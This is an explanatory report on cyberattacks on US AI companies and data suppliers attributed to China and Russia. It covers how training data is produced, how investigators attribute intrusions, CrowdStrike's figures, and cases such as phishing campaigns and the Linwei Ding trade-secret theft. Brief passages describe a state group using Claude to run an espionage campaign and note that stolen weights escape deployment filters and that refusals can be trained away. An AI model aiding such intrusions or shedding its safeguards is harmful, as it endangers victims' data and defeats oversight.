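# Cyberattacks on US AI and data companies attributed to China and Russia, and their motives for seeking training data

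## What training data is and which companies hold it

Hackers and fraudsters target United States companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the smaller firms that make data for them. Governments, security firms and the developers themselves attribute some of this activity to actors in China and Russia. The intruders' aims are often less clear than their methods. One possible aim is to obtain training data, which consists of the text, images, recordings, human judgements and model outputs that an AI model learns from. Anyone can download some of this material, but other parts cost hundreds of dollars an hour to produce. A rival developer could save that money by stealing them, but this motive is not evidence that a theft took place.

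### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most leading developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is an exception. It released the family of models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) together with the data and code for every stage of development. The largest has 32 billion weights, which is small compared with the leading commercial models, so its data quantities are a guide to the proportions of different kinds of data but not to the amounts OpenAI or Google uses.

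Pretraining comes first and uses over 90% of the computing. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The Olmo team assembled 5.93 trillion tokens for this, about 76% from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from computer code. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a free public archive, but most of the raw material was not useful until it had been sorted. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 252.6 billion archived documents to 9.7 billion.

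A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on worked examples, each a request paired with a good response. Olmo 3's reasoning model used about 2.3 million of these examples. Next, in the standard method described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model produces several answers to one question, people rank them, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

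Developers can make this kind of data without people. The Olmo team used 200,000 pairs of answers that no person had ranked, treating the answer from a 32-billion-weight model as the preferred one and the answer from a much weaker model of the same family as the rejected one. Other developers' models also wrote many of the worked examples, a practice called distillation. These cheap substitutes somewhat limit the value of human-made data to a thief.

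The last stage is reinforcement learning on graded tasks. The model attempts each task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Olmo 3 used roughly 100,000 such tasks. A computer can grade mathematics and programming tasks by comparing the result with a reference answer or running the code. Legal memos and diagnoses can't be checked this way, so developers pay lawyers and doctors to write grading criteria for them.

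### An example of expert data

Expert data is training data that paid specialists write or grade. In an invented example, a doctor writes a question asking whether a GP can safely prescribe the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for a simple bladder infection in a 70-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin. The doctor then writes a reference answer, which says the prescription is not safe without precautions because co-trimoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin and can raise her risk of bleeding within days. Nitrofurantoin is usually a better choice if her kidneys work well enough. If she has to take co-trimoxazole, she needs an early clotting test. Finally, the doctor writes a scoring rule, or rubric. The right-hand column shows the rubric applied to one answer from an AI model.

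| Criterion | Points | Score of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names the interaction and the risk of bleeding | 4 | 4 |
| Offers another antibiotic or an early clotting test | 3 | 3 |
| Makes nitrofurantoin depend on kidney function | 2 | 0 (left out) |
| Uses words the patient could follow | 1 | 1 |
| Tells her to stop warfarin on her own | −5 | 0 (does not do so) |

The answer earns 8 points out of 10. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as a weighted sum, r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where each w is the weight of a criterion and each s is the answer's score on it (here 1 or 0). A judge, usually another language model, assigns each s. Suppose four attempts at the warfarin question score 8, 3, 10 and 3. The average is 6, and training makes answers like those that scored 8 and 10 more likely. If all four had scored the same, the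 group would provide no training signal, and the Olmo team discards such groups.

This step needs only the question and the rubric, not the doctor's own answer, and both can be reused on any model any number of times. The detail in the rubric also matters, since *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training against checklists clearly beat training on a single overall rating. Small datasets can have some effect. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each, trained on four-fifths of them, and raised the average score on the rest from 0.756 to 0.795. The gain is probably overstated, because 0.795 is the score of the best of ten saved versions, which was chosen using the same prompts that measured the gain.

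The work is slow. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes several hundred contractors on one project who write sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Each task takes several hours, and other workers then review the result. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that lawyers can earn up to $400 an hour for teaching and grading models. The resulting data takes up very little space. A hundred thousand items the length of the warfarin example would fit on a cheap memory stick, while the Olmo team's filtered web text came to 36.5 terabytes.

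### Who holds what

AI developers hold the widest range of training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The sources include web pages from its own crawler, licensed collections, scanned books and other physical texts, conversations from users who allow it, machine-generated data, and private data sets from third parties. Anthropic discloses only that the third-party data sets cover "diverse domains and content types". The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish these summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 of them, found that vagueness and gaps were common. Outsiders therefore have no inventory to check a file against when it turns up elsewhere.

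Much of the expert data comes from data suppliers, the companies that make, label or collect training data for developers. Mercor, of San Francisco, recruits professionals and sells what they write. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network and is valued at $20 billion. About 91% of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from model developers, and roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, as 茄子 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, which builds copies of office software in which AI agents can practise whole tasks.

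Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, an older company in the business, for $14.3 billion in June 2025, and other customers reportedly left soon afterwards (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They were probably worried that Meta, a competitor, could see which questions they commissioned and work out which weaknesses they were trying to fix. Surge AI specialises in human rankings and expert judgements, and Turing also supplies specialist training data.

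These firms have overlapping customers. Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and a smaller rival, AfterQuery, count Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among their clients, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Post story. One intrusion at a supplier could therefore expose the work of several competing developers. Sales to Chinese companies made up about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the same account. A Chinese developer's possession of American expert data therefore doesn't prove theft, because the developer may have bought it.

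Suppliers also hold a lot of information about their workers. One Mercor recruit in 凤凰网's feature did a video interview with an AI, then had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. A breach like Mercor's in March 2026 can expose people's private details, customers' data sets, or both.

Most AI developers rent some of their computing capacity from cloud hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so copies of their training data and model weights are stored on the hosts' machines. An intruder with a stolen password can reach those copies through the developer's account without breaking into the host's own systems.

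The remaining holders may not see themselves as part of the AI business. Hospitals have scans and case notes, carmakers have camera footage, and app companies have records of what people tap and type. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade by 硅星人Pro, describes the founder of a profitable app company asking a contact at the Chinese developer DeepSeek where models are heading. The contact advises giving up the product and selling the data. Unnamed industry sources in the report quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's path through an app, and about 10,000 yuan for a workplace task with every step recorded. Actual sales may close lower, but these quotes mean that an ordinary company can have a buyer for its logs.

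### What a thief could do with data, weights, code or plans

Weights are the quickest to exploit because whoever copies them can run the model at once, given enough suitable chips, without paying for any of the training. At two bytes per number, the largest Olmo 3 model is a file of about 64 gigabytes. A thief would also escape some of the owner's controls, because filters that run alongside a model are not copied with its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but differ in the safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and hacking. Refusals trained into the weights would be copied, though further training can weaken them. But stolen weights become outdated as newer models appear, and they do not reveal the data used to train them.

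To use stolen training data, a thief needs a model, computers and people who know how to train. These requirements are less demanding than they sound, because many capable models are free to download. Foody's sales pitch to businesses is that they can start from one of these models and improve it for a fraction of what the leading developers spend. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. The stages after pretraining took only about nine of those days. A thief with a good base model and a stolen set of graded tasks could start with those later stages, and could reuse the tasks on the next model. Expert data is therefore a more plausible target than pretraining text, most of which a competitor can collect for itself.

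Source code saves engineering time. The Olmo team made its reinforcement learning four times as fast by changing its methods and software, and processed worked examples eight times as fast after moving that stage to different code. Code can also contain passwords or reveal security flaws, so an intruder may want it just to get further into a company's systems.

A rival who steals a company's research plans and notes can skip experiments the company has already run, including those that failed. Ettinger and colleagues found that more training on worked answers from one strong outside model, Qwen3 32B, made their own model worse. They published that result, but a commercial developer would probably keep it secret, and a rival who read the internal memo would avoid the same mistake. The stolen information can be a few pages of text or what a departing employee remembers.

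### Victim, tool and purpose

Headlines about AI and hacking conflate three kinds of event. In one kind, the victim is an AI company. Intruders break into AI developers for the same reasons they break into banks and law firms, including to steal customers' messages, passwords or money, or to gain access to another organisation. The victim's business alone therefore does not show what the intruder wanted.

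In other attacks, the attacker uses an AI model as a tool, and the victim can be anyone. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group took login details and proprietary information, but Anthropic does not name training data as the aim.

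Attackers may also steal data for AI training from a company that has no connection with AI. Someone who copies a hospital's scans to train a diagnostic model is stealing training data, even if the hospital doesn't call it that. This is the hardest of the three to establish. A company can find evidence of an intrusion in its own logs, and a model provider can find evidence in its logs that an attacker used its model, but victims cannot inspect the computers on which stolen files are later used for training.

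## How attacks are counted, attributed to a state and given a motive

A company that finds an intruder in its network usually starts with a few traces, such as an unfamiliar program or a login from an odd address. Concluding from these that China or Russia wanted its training data takes several inferences, and any of them can be wrong. One is attribution, the judgement of who carried out the attack. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin explains that the word can refer to the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible. An accusation against a state is about the responsible party. Tracing an attack to a computer in Shanghai doesn't identify that party, since someone elsewhere may control the computer.

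### How investigators identify an attacker

*Threat Attribution Framework* (Hilt) describes how the security company Trend Micro attributes attacks. Analysts sort the evidence under four headings: the attacker, the attacker's tools, the infrastructure (the servers and addresses behind the attack) and the victims. Common types of evidence have fixed scores, which combine a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source with a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information, A and 1 being the best. Malware that the attackers wrote themselves scores A2, and a single internet address scores D4. Analysts become more confident when evidence under several headings agrees, but only if they can rule out the strongest rival explanation. They also have to allow for false clues that attackers plant.

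Custom malware is good evidence of who carried out an attack because it takes effort to write and groups tend to reuse it. *Unveiling WARP PANDA*, by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a group that the company links to China and identifies partly by three programs. One of them, BRICKSTORM, gives attackers hidden access and is disguised as part of the software companies use to manage their servers. CrowdStrike has seen no other group use it, but other firms think several China-linked groups may do so. If they are right, BRICKSTORM still points to China but is weaker evidence for one particular group.

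Internet addresses are weak evidence of who carried out an attack, because attackers work through other people's equipment. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes a covert network of about 8,000 hijacked devices, roughly a fifth of which were guessing passwords at any given time. A Chinese group then used logins that the network had obtained, so the people who guess a password and the people who use it may belong to different groups. CrowdStrike's *Murky Panda trusted relationship threat in cloud* reports that another China-linked group, MURKY PANDA, has probably used hijacked home and small-office devices in the target's own country. An attack on an American company would then seem to come from an American address.

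Online accounts can also help identify attackers. Trend Micro gives a B2 rating to a nickname that appears on several forums, because someone else could have bought or imitated it. WARP PANDA's operators visited a Chinese-language page on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a weak sign that they read Chinese. Analysts also compare the times at which intruders type commands with office hours and public holidays in a suspected country. Office hours are limited evidence, because Beijing is in the same time zone as Singapore, Perth and the Russian city of Irkutsk. WARP PANDA and MURKY PANDA have both altered timestamps on their victims' systems.

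Time and place are better evidence of who was behind an attack when the attacker had to be physically present, because an outsider could fake a Chinese internet address far more easily than a series of visits to Chinese hotel rooms. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes an operation in March 2026 against employees of an American agricultural biotechnology company who were attending a conference in Hainan, China. Someone installed a spying program called FlowCloud on several of their laptops, in some cases at 19:52 and 21:57 local time, when the owners were probably at dinner. At least one laptop was in a hotel room. Each laptop restarted unexpectedly just before FlowCloud began to run, and there was no sign of an attack over the network, so CrowdStrike concluded that someone had started the laptops from a USB stick. It attributes the operation to OVERCAST PANDA, the only group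 it knows to use FlowCloud.

The choice of victims scores B2 in Trend Micro's scheme. It reflects what an attacker wants, but several attackers may want the same thing. In at least one intrusion, WARP PANDA opened the mailboxes of employees who worked on subjects of interest to the Chinese government. Analysts risk circular reasoning if they use the choice of victims to help attribute an attack to China and then use China's interests to explain that choice, because they count the same fact twice.

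Governments can add intercepted communications and human sources, which Lin includes among the evidence used for attribution, but they seldom publish this material. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* (2023), a study of governments' public accusations, found that only some of the accusations mentioned evidence and a few gave a level of confidence. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust the accusing government.

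When investigators state a level of confidence, it may apply to a different claim from the one a reader has in mind. In its account of WARP PANDA, CrowdStrike forecasts with "moderate confidence" that the group will continue its operations. It calls the group's motive only "likely" and gives no confidence level for the link to China.

A hacking group's name can also make an attribution look firmer than it is. CrowdStrike uses PANDA for groups it links to China, BEAR for Russia and SPIDER for criminals. Western governments attribute COZY BEAR, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The label "China-nexus" is less specific and can cover an intelligence service, a hacking contractor such as i-Soon, or a group that works in the state's interest. CrowdStrike also tracks more than 150 clusters of activity that don't yet meet its standard for a name.

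### Why motive is a separate inference

Investigators can know that one group carried out a series of attacks and still not know why. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of attacks on several medical organisations in which the attackers use the same security flaws and servers. It would track them as one cluster and mark the motive as unknown. Trend Micro includes a word for the motive in its names for groups, such as Earth for espionage and Water for money, and has a temporary label for when the motive is unclear.

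In at least two cases, MURKY PANDA broke into companies that provide software over the internet. In at least one, it almost certainly took the secret key that the company's software used to log in to customers' systems, and then read the customers' email. It also broke into a Microsoft reseller and gained administrator rights over all the reseller's customers. An investigator who looked only at the software company might have concluded the intruders wanted its code. The files they opened are better evidence of what they wanted, although an intruder who copies a whole disk may want only one folder on it.

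An accusation that a foreign developer has stolen training data and used it combines four claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone entered a system | Malware, unexplained logins, recorded commands | The victim and its security firm |
| The intruder copied data | Outgoing transfers, or files offered for sale | The victim, or whoever finds the files |
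| The data included training data | A list of the files taken, or a sample that matches the originals | The victim and its customers |
| Someone trained a model on it | The developer's records, an insider's account, or traces in the model's answers | Mostly the developer that trained the model |

The Hainan operation supports only the claim that attackers broke in, because CrowdStrike says the victims contained such intrusions before OVERCAST PANDA had collected what it wanted. WARP PANDA's intrusions also support the claim that data was copied. The group downloaded internal files about one victim's network engineering and its response to security incidents, but CrowdStrike does not mention training data among the material taken. Collecting a model's outputs through ordinary accounts may involve no break-in, so in those cases the evidence starts with copying.

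Motive is separate from this sequence. An intruder may want training data and leave with nothing, or may take it by accident in a bulk theft. A victim with no record of copying also can't safely conclude that nothing was copied, because both WARP PANDA and MURKY PANDA have deleted traces of their activity.

### CrowdStrike's report on the technology sector

CrowdStrike (2026) released its *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* on 9 June 2026 under the headline "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". The report covers 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. It draws on the work of the team that tracks attackers and hunts for them in customers' systems, so it probably under-represents companies that don't use CrowdStrike and intrusions that nobody noticed. The report names five China-linked groups that targeted technology more than any other industry: MURKY PANDA, MUSTANG PANDA, OVERCAST PANDA,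 SUNRISE PANDA and WARP PANDA.

The press release states as fact that the groups are stepping up espionage "to steal the AI capabilities and intellectual property" that they can't build fast enough. CrowdStrike is more careful in its own summary of the report, where it writes that the operations "appear to be driven" by an interest in technology, intellectual property and other information that the Chinese Communist Party wants. It describes AI capabilities as "likely a high-value target", which it infers from China's policy of technological self-sufficiency. This inference is reasonable but is based on what the Chinese state needs, not on a list of stolen files. The summary also gives access to the technology companies' customers as a motive. On the report's download page, CrowdStrike lists the targeting of "AI and IP" among the main findings and says it serves intelligence collection and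 long-term access.

Neither the press release nor the summary describes the theft of a particular model, set of weights or collection of training data. CrowdStrike did not identify the companies attacked, as Insurance Journal (2026) noted. Two days after the release, The Washington Times (2026) nevertheless reported that the five groups "are stealing valuable AI technology".

Most of CrowdStrike's examples do not concern training data. SUNRISE PANDA targeted technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, especially their mail systems, which may have given it access to government messages. WARP PANDA repeatedly broke into North American technology companies and kept its access.

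The new report links MURKY PANDA to password spraying against more than 340 organisations, the largest count for any group covered here. In password spraying, an attacker tries one common password on many accounts instead of many passwords on one account, which avoids locking the accounts. The group has been active since at least 2023 and matches the activity that other firms call Silk Typhoon. It has concentrated on government, technology, universities, law firms and professional services in North America, and CrowdStrike has seen it take emails and sensitive documents from prominent targets.

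CrowdStrike's two accounts of this campaign differ. In its press release, CrowdStrike says the campaign "impacted" more than 340 "U.S.-based entities". In its summary, it describes the organisations as "primarily" American and from many sectors, with technology among the most affected. Neither account gives the number of passwords that worked. The figure of 340 counts organisations that MURKY PANDA tried to enter, and the number it entered could be much smaller.

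### What the percentages measure

The figures that newspapers quoted from the report do not all describe shares of the same total.

| Share | Who | Share of what, within the technology sector |
|---|---|---|
| More than 58% | China-linked groups | State-sponsored "targeted intrusions" |
| 47% | FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group | State-sponsored interactive intrusions |
| 65% | Criminals | All interactive intrusions |

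An intrusion is interactive when a person, rather than an automated program, is working inside the victim's system. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's operatives use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, and their pay goes to the North Korean government. The Chinese share of 58% and the North Korean share of 47% can't be parts of one total, because they add up to 105%. CrowdStrike's podcast episode *China Targets Technology to Steal AI Capabilities It Can’t Build* (2026) describes the 58% as a share of interactive intrusions, which can't be right if the 47% is also a share of them.

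CrowdStrike doesn't explain the difference in its summaries. The "targeted" total may leave out the fake workers, whom CrowdStrike describes elsewhere as opportunistic and has excluded from at least one other calculation. The total may also include automated attacks.

The interactive figures do set a ceiling on the share of states other than North Korea. Criminals account for 65% of interactive intrusions. If states were behind all of the remaining 35%, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's 47% of those would be about 16% of the total. That leaves at most about 19% for China, Russia, Iran, every other state and other North Korean groups. If the 58% is China's share of what remains once the fake workers are removed, China-linked groups made roughly 11% of all interactive intrusions in the sector. Unlike the 19% ceiling, this estimate depends on a guess about CrowdStrike's method.

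A later CrowdStrike count gives a similar overall picture, although its figures differ. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026), released on 3 August, covers July 2025 to June 2026 and includes automated attacks for the first time. It attributes 59% of intrusions in the technology sector to states and 41% to criminals, almost the reverse of the June figures. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA accounts for 44% of all intrusions in the sector, which leaves 15% for all other state groups. The report also gives FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's share of state intrusions as 55%. This figure may cover all industries, because 55% of the technology sector's 59% would be only 32%, not 44%. If it does refer to technology, the other state groups' share would be about 27%. None of the five most active groups in the sector is Chinese; two are North Korean and three are criminal.

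A small share of intrusions can still do a lot of damage. WARP PANDA entered one victim's network in late 2023, and CrowdStrike identified the group's activity in the summer of 2025. A long intrusion like that may count once, the same as a brief criminal one. The percentages don't support the impression that most hackers inside American technology companies are Chinese spies, but they can't be used to measure how much information China has obtained.

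They are even less useful as a measure of attacks on AI companies. CrowdStrike's technology sector includes businesses that develop or distribute hardware, semiconductors and software, as well as IT services and consulting firms, so it covers companies that repair office networks and might also cover OpenAI. The sector is also worldwide, and only about 54% of the activity in the August report affected North American organisations. CrowdStrike has ranked technology as the most targeted industry for nine years running, since well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so current demand for AI can't be the main reason it ranks first.

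### Accusers' interests and official denials

Security companies sell protection, and alarming reports help them sell it. CrowdStrike's press release ends with a description of its product and a link to a free trial. In the release, Adam Meyers, who leads the team behind the report, says Chinese espionage shows that AI capabilities are "the prize adversaries are after". This is stronger than anything in the company's summary. But CrowdStrike also sees attacks directly on its customers' machines, and for WARP PANDA it published digital fingerprints of the malware. Other investigators can use these to check whether the same program was on another network, but not to find out what the intruder wanted.

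AI developers have the best records of what happened on their own systems, but they also have reasons to present those records selectively. A developer looks less careless if a foreign intelligence service carried out the breach, and American developers benefit when their government restricts Chinese competitors. Developers may also under-report thefts, because admitting one can frighten customers and investors. An admission that harms the developer therefore deserves more weight than an accusation that helps it.

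Governments can use secret intelligence, and they make accusations to support policies. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of large-scale efforts to distil American models, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). A congressional committee has backed legislation to punish foreign actors that extract technical features of American models. But during President Trump's visit to China, the two governments agreed to start talks on AI, which gives Washington a reason to withhold some findings.

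China rejected the White House accusation. The Chinese embassy in Washington also dismissed CrowdStrike's report, according to Insurance Journal. A spokesperson said China opposes hacking and fights it under the law, and objected to "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Russia has long issued similar denials. After American officials suspected it of the SolarWinds hacks in 2020, its embassy in Washington said Russia does not conduct offensive operations in cyberspace. These general denials are weak evidence in any particular case, because they do not address the malware, the accounts or the timing, and a government that was responsible would probably deny it too.

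## Chinese espionage against US AI companies and researchers

CrowdStrike doesn't name the companies behind its figures, so outsiders can't check what intruders took from them. More is publicly known about four other cases. In two, groups that investigators link to China ran phishing campaigns, which use deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or run harmful programs. In the third, a hacker whom nobody has publicly identified breached OpenAI's internal forum. In the fourth, a Google engineer stole the company's files.

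### The 2026 phishing of AI policy experts

*Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the American email security company Proofpoint, describes phishing in July 2026 by a group that the company calls TA419 and considers "China-aligned". *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the group has tried to steal logins from think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Nobody had described the group publicly until Proofpoint's report of 1 October 2026.

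The group impersonated real people in its emails. In February 2026 it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and contacted an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. In the subject line, it asked for feedback on the military use of Anthropic's model Claude, according to a CNN report cited in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). From 8 July the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House's science and technology office, and then Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. It invited recipients to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate committee's report on AI export controls.

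The attackers first sent a harmless email. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. The page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft as the victim typed them, so the login worked normally. The attackers could then copy the session cookie, data that shows Microsoft's servers that a user has already logged in, and use it to open the account without the password or a new code. Some later emails carried malware, according to Stan.

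Proofpoint declined to name the targets but counted fewer than ten, at a handful of organisations. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) identifies one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the invitation from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off", checked with others in the field and realised that an impostor had sent it. Parker knew of one other person who had received a suspicious message in her name in early July. Neither AsiaOne nor Mascellino reports a stolen login. The public evidence therefore shows attempts to get into accounts but not whether any succeeded, so it doesn't establish data theft.

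Nor is there any sign that the group broke into Anthropic. It used an employee's name, which requires no access to the company.

Proofpoint based its link to China on the group's malware, its servers and its targets, which match the priorities of Chinese intelligence. The targets are weaker evidence than the malware and servers, since many governments and companies would like to know what Washington plans to do about AI. The label "China-aligned", like "China-nexus", does not specify who employs the hackers. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

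Proofpoint saw the motive as "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Stan overstates this as an interest in policy rather than a desire to steal technology, but the word "alone" allows for both. Still, the targets worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, so their mailboxes were more likely to contain draft rules and private conversations with officials than training data. Early knowledge of an export rule, for example, could help Chinese companies decide which chips to buy before the rule took effect.

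Proofpoint found that another China-aligned group, TA415, used the same method in July and August 2025 against American experts on trade, economic policy and relations with China. It posed first as the US-China Business Council and then as John Moolenaar, the congressman who chairs the House committee on competition with China. Proofpoint regards TA419's emails about AI as an extension of that group's existing work on defence, national security, energy and foreign policy. This seems right, because AI policy is now important enough for spies to follow it as they follow trade policy, and would be even if China had all the training data it needed.

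### SweetSpecter and OpenAI

In May 2024, a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_SweetSpecter sent phishing emails to American organisations that work on AI, according to the company's *Security Brief*. The group was trying to install SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all with a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation that it did not name. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that the attackers used a free email account and a message about AI.

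OpenAI was probably that organisation. In October 2024 it announced that SweetSpecter had tried to phish its employees earlier that year, and its account included an image supplied by Proofpoint. OpenAI said the attackers posed as a ChatGPT user asking for help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". A recipient who opened the contents would have seen a list of what looked like ChatGPT error messages while SugarGh0st started in the background. The program could run commands, take screenshots and copy data off the machine. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails, so this case also shows only an attempted intrusion.

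The link to China is weaker than it is for TA419. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0stRAT, an old and widely shared program used mostly by Chinese-speaking attackers. Cisco Talos, which first described SugarGh0st in November 2023, suggested that its operators worked in Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces of the language in the group's earlier campaigns but had no further intelligence to support the attribution. Unless someone planted them, such traces help identify who wrote or ran a program, but they don't show who paid for the work. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) calls the group "suspected China-based", which refers only to its location. The article also connects the attack to fears that "bad actors in Beijing" want American AI secrets, but neither company published evidence of that.

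There is better evidence that the group was interested in AI. Attackers had previously used SugarGh0st against people in Central and East Asia, so a campaign against a few people around one American AI organisation was a clear change. Proofpoint noted that the targets were AI experts and that the email mentioned an AI tool, but it could not tie the campaign with high confidence to a specific state objective. SugarGh0st can copy anything on a computer, so its use does not show which files the group wanted. They could have been after source code, research plans, customers' conversations, training data or a password that would give them further access to the network.

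### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum

OpenAI lost little by announcing an attack it had blocked, but it did not announce a successful one. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

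This case therefore supports the claim that someone entered a system and took information, but not that the information was training data. OpenAI did not blame a state. It believed the hacker acted alone, but this is hard to assess because the company published no evidence for it and had not asked the FBI to investigate. The breach is associated with China because Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo afterwards arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He was warning about future theft, though people sometimes cite the breach as an example of it.

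Employees' discussions can still be valuable to a competitor, for the same reason as stolen research notes.

### Linwei Ding and Google's designs

The best documented theft was by an employee and involved no hacking. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centres. The Department of Justice summarised the trial evidence in a January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal account on Google's cloud service. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

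The files described the machines on which Google trains and runs large AI models. They covered:

- the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and the systems built around them
- Google's systems of graphics processors, the more common kind of AI chip
- software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer
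- a custom network card, the SmartNIC, which moves data quickly between machines

Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Ding's files contain a lot of information about how to build a computer for training AI models, but no training data. Courthouse News wrote that they included "the foundational data" for Google's supercomputing data centres. The phrase refers to technical information about the centres.

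Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late in 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the programmes that recruit people to contribute to China's economic and technological growth. He wrote in his application that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

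Prosecutors sorted the files into seven categories of trade secret and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. Each theft count carried up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. An FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

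On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft. Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that prosecutors did not have to show that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft, only that Ding intended or knew that it would benefit one. He found the evidence of this insufficient. Under this standard, someone who stole secrets to get rich in China might not be guilty of economic espionage. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains the decision by saying that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China, but the law does not require them to prove that.

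Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can weaken the proof that a theft was meant to help a foreign government. The dates make the prosecution's case harder because Ding had finished copying the files to his cloud account by about April 2023 and applied to the talent plan late that year. The application is therefore only indirect evidence of what he intended while copying.

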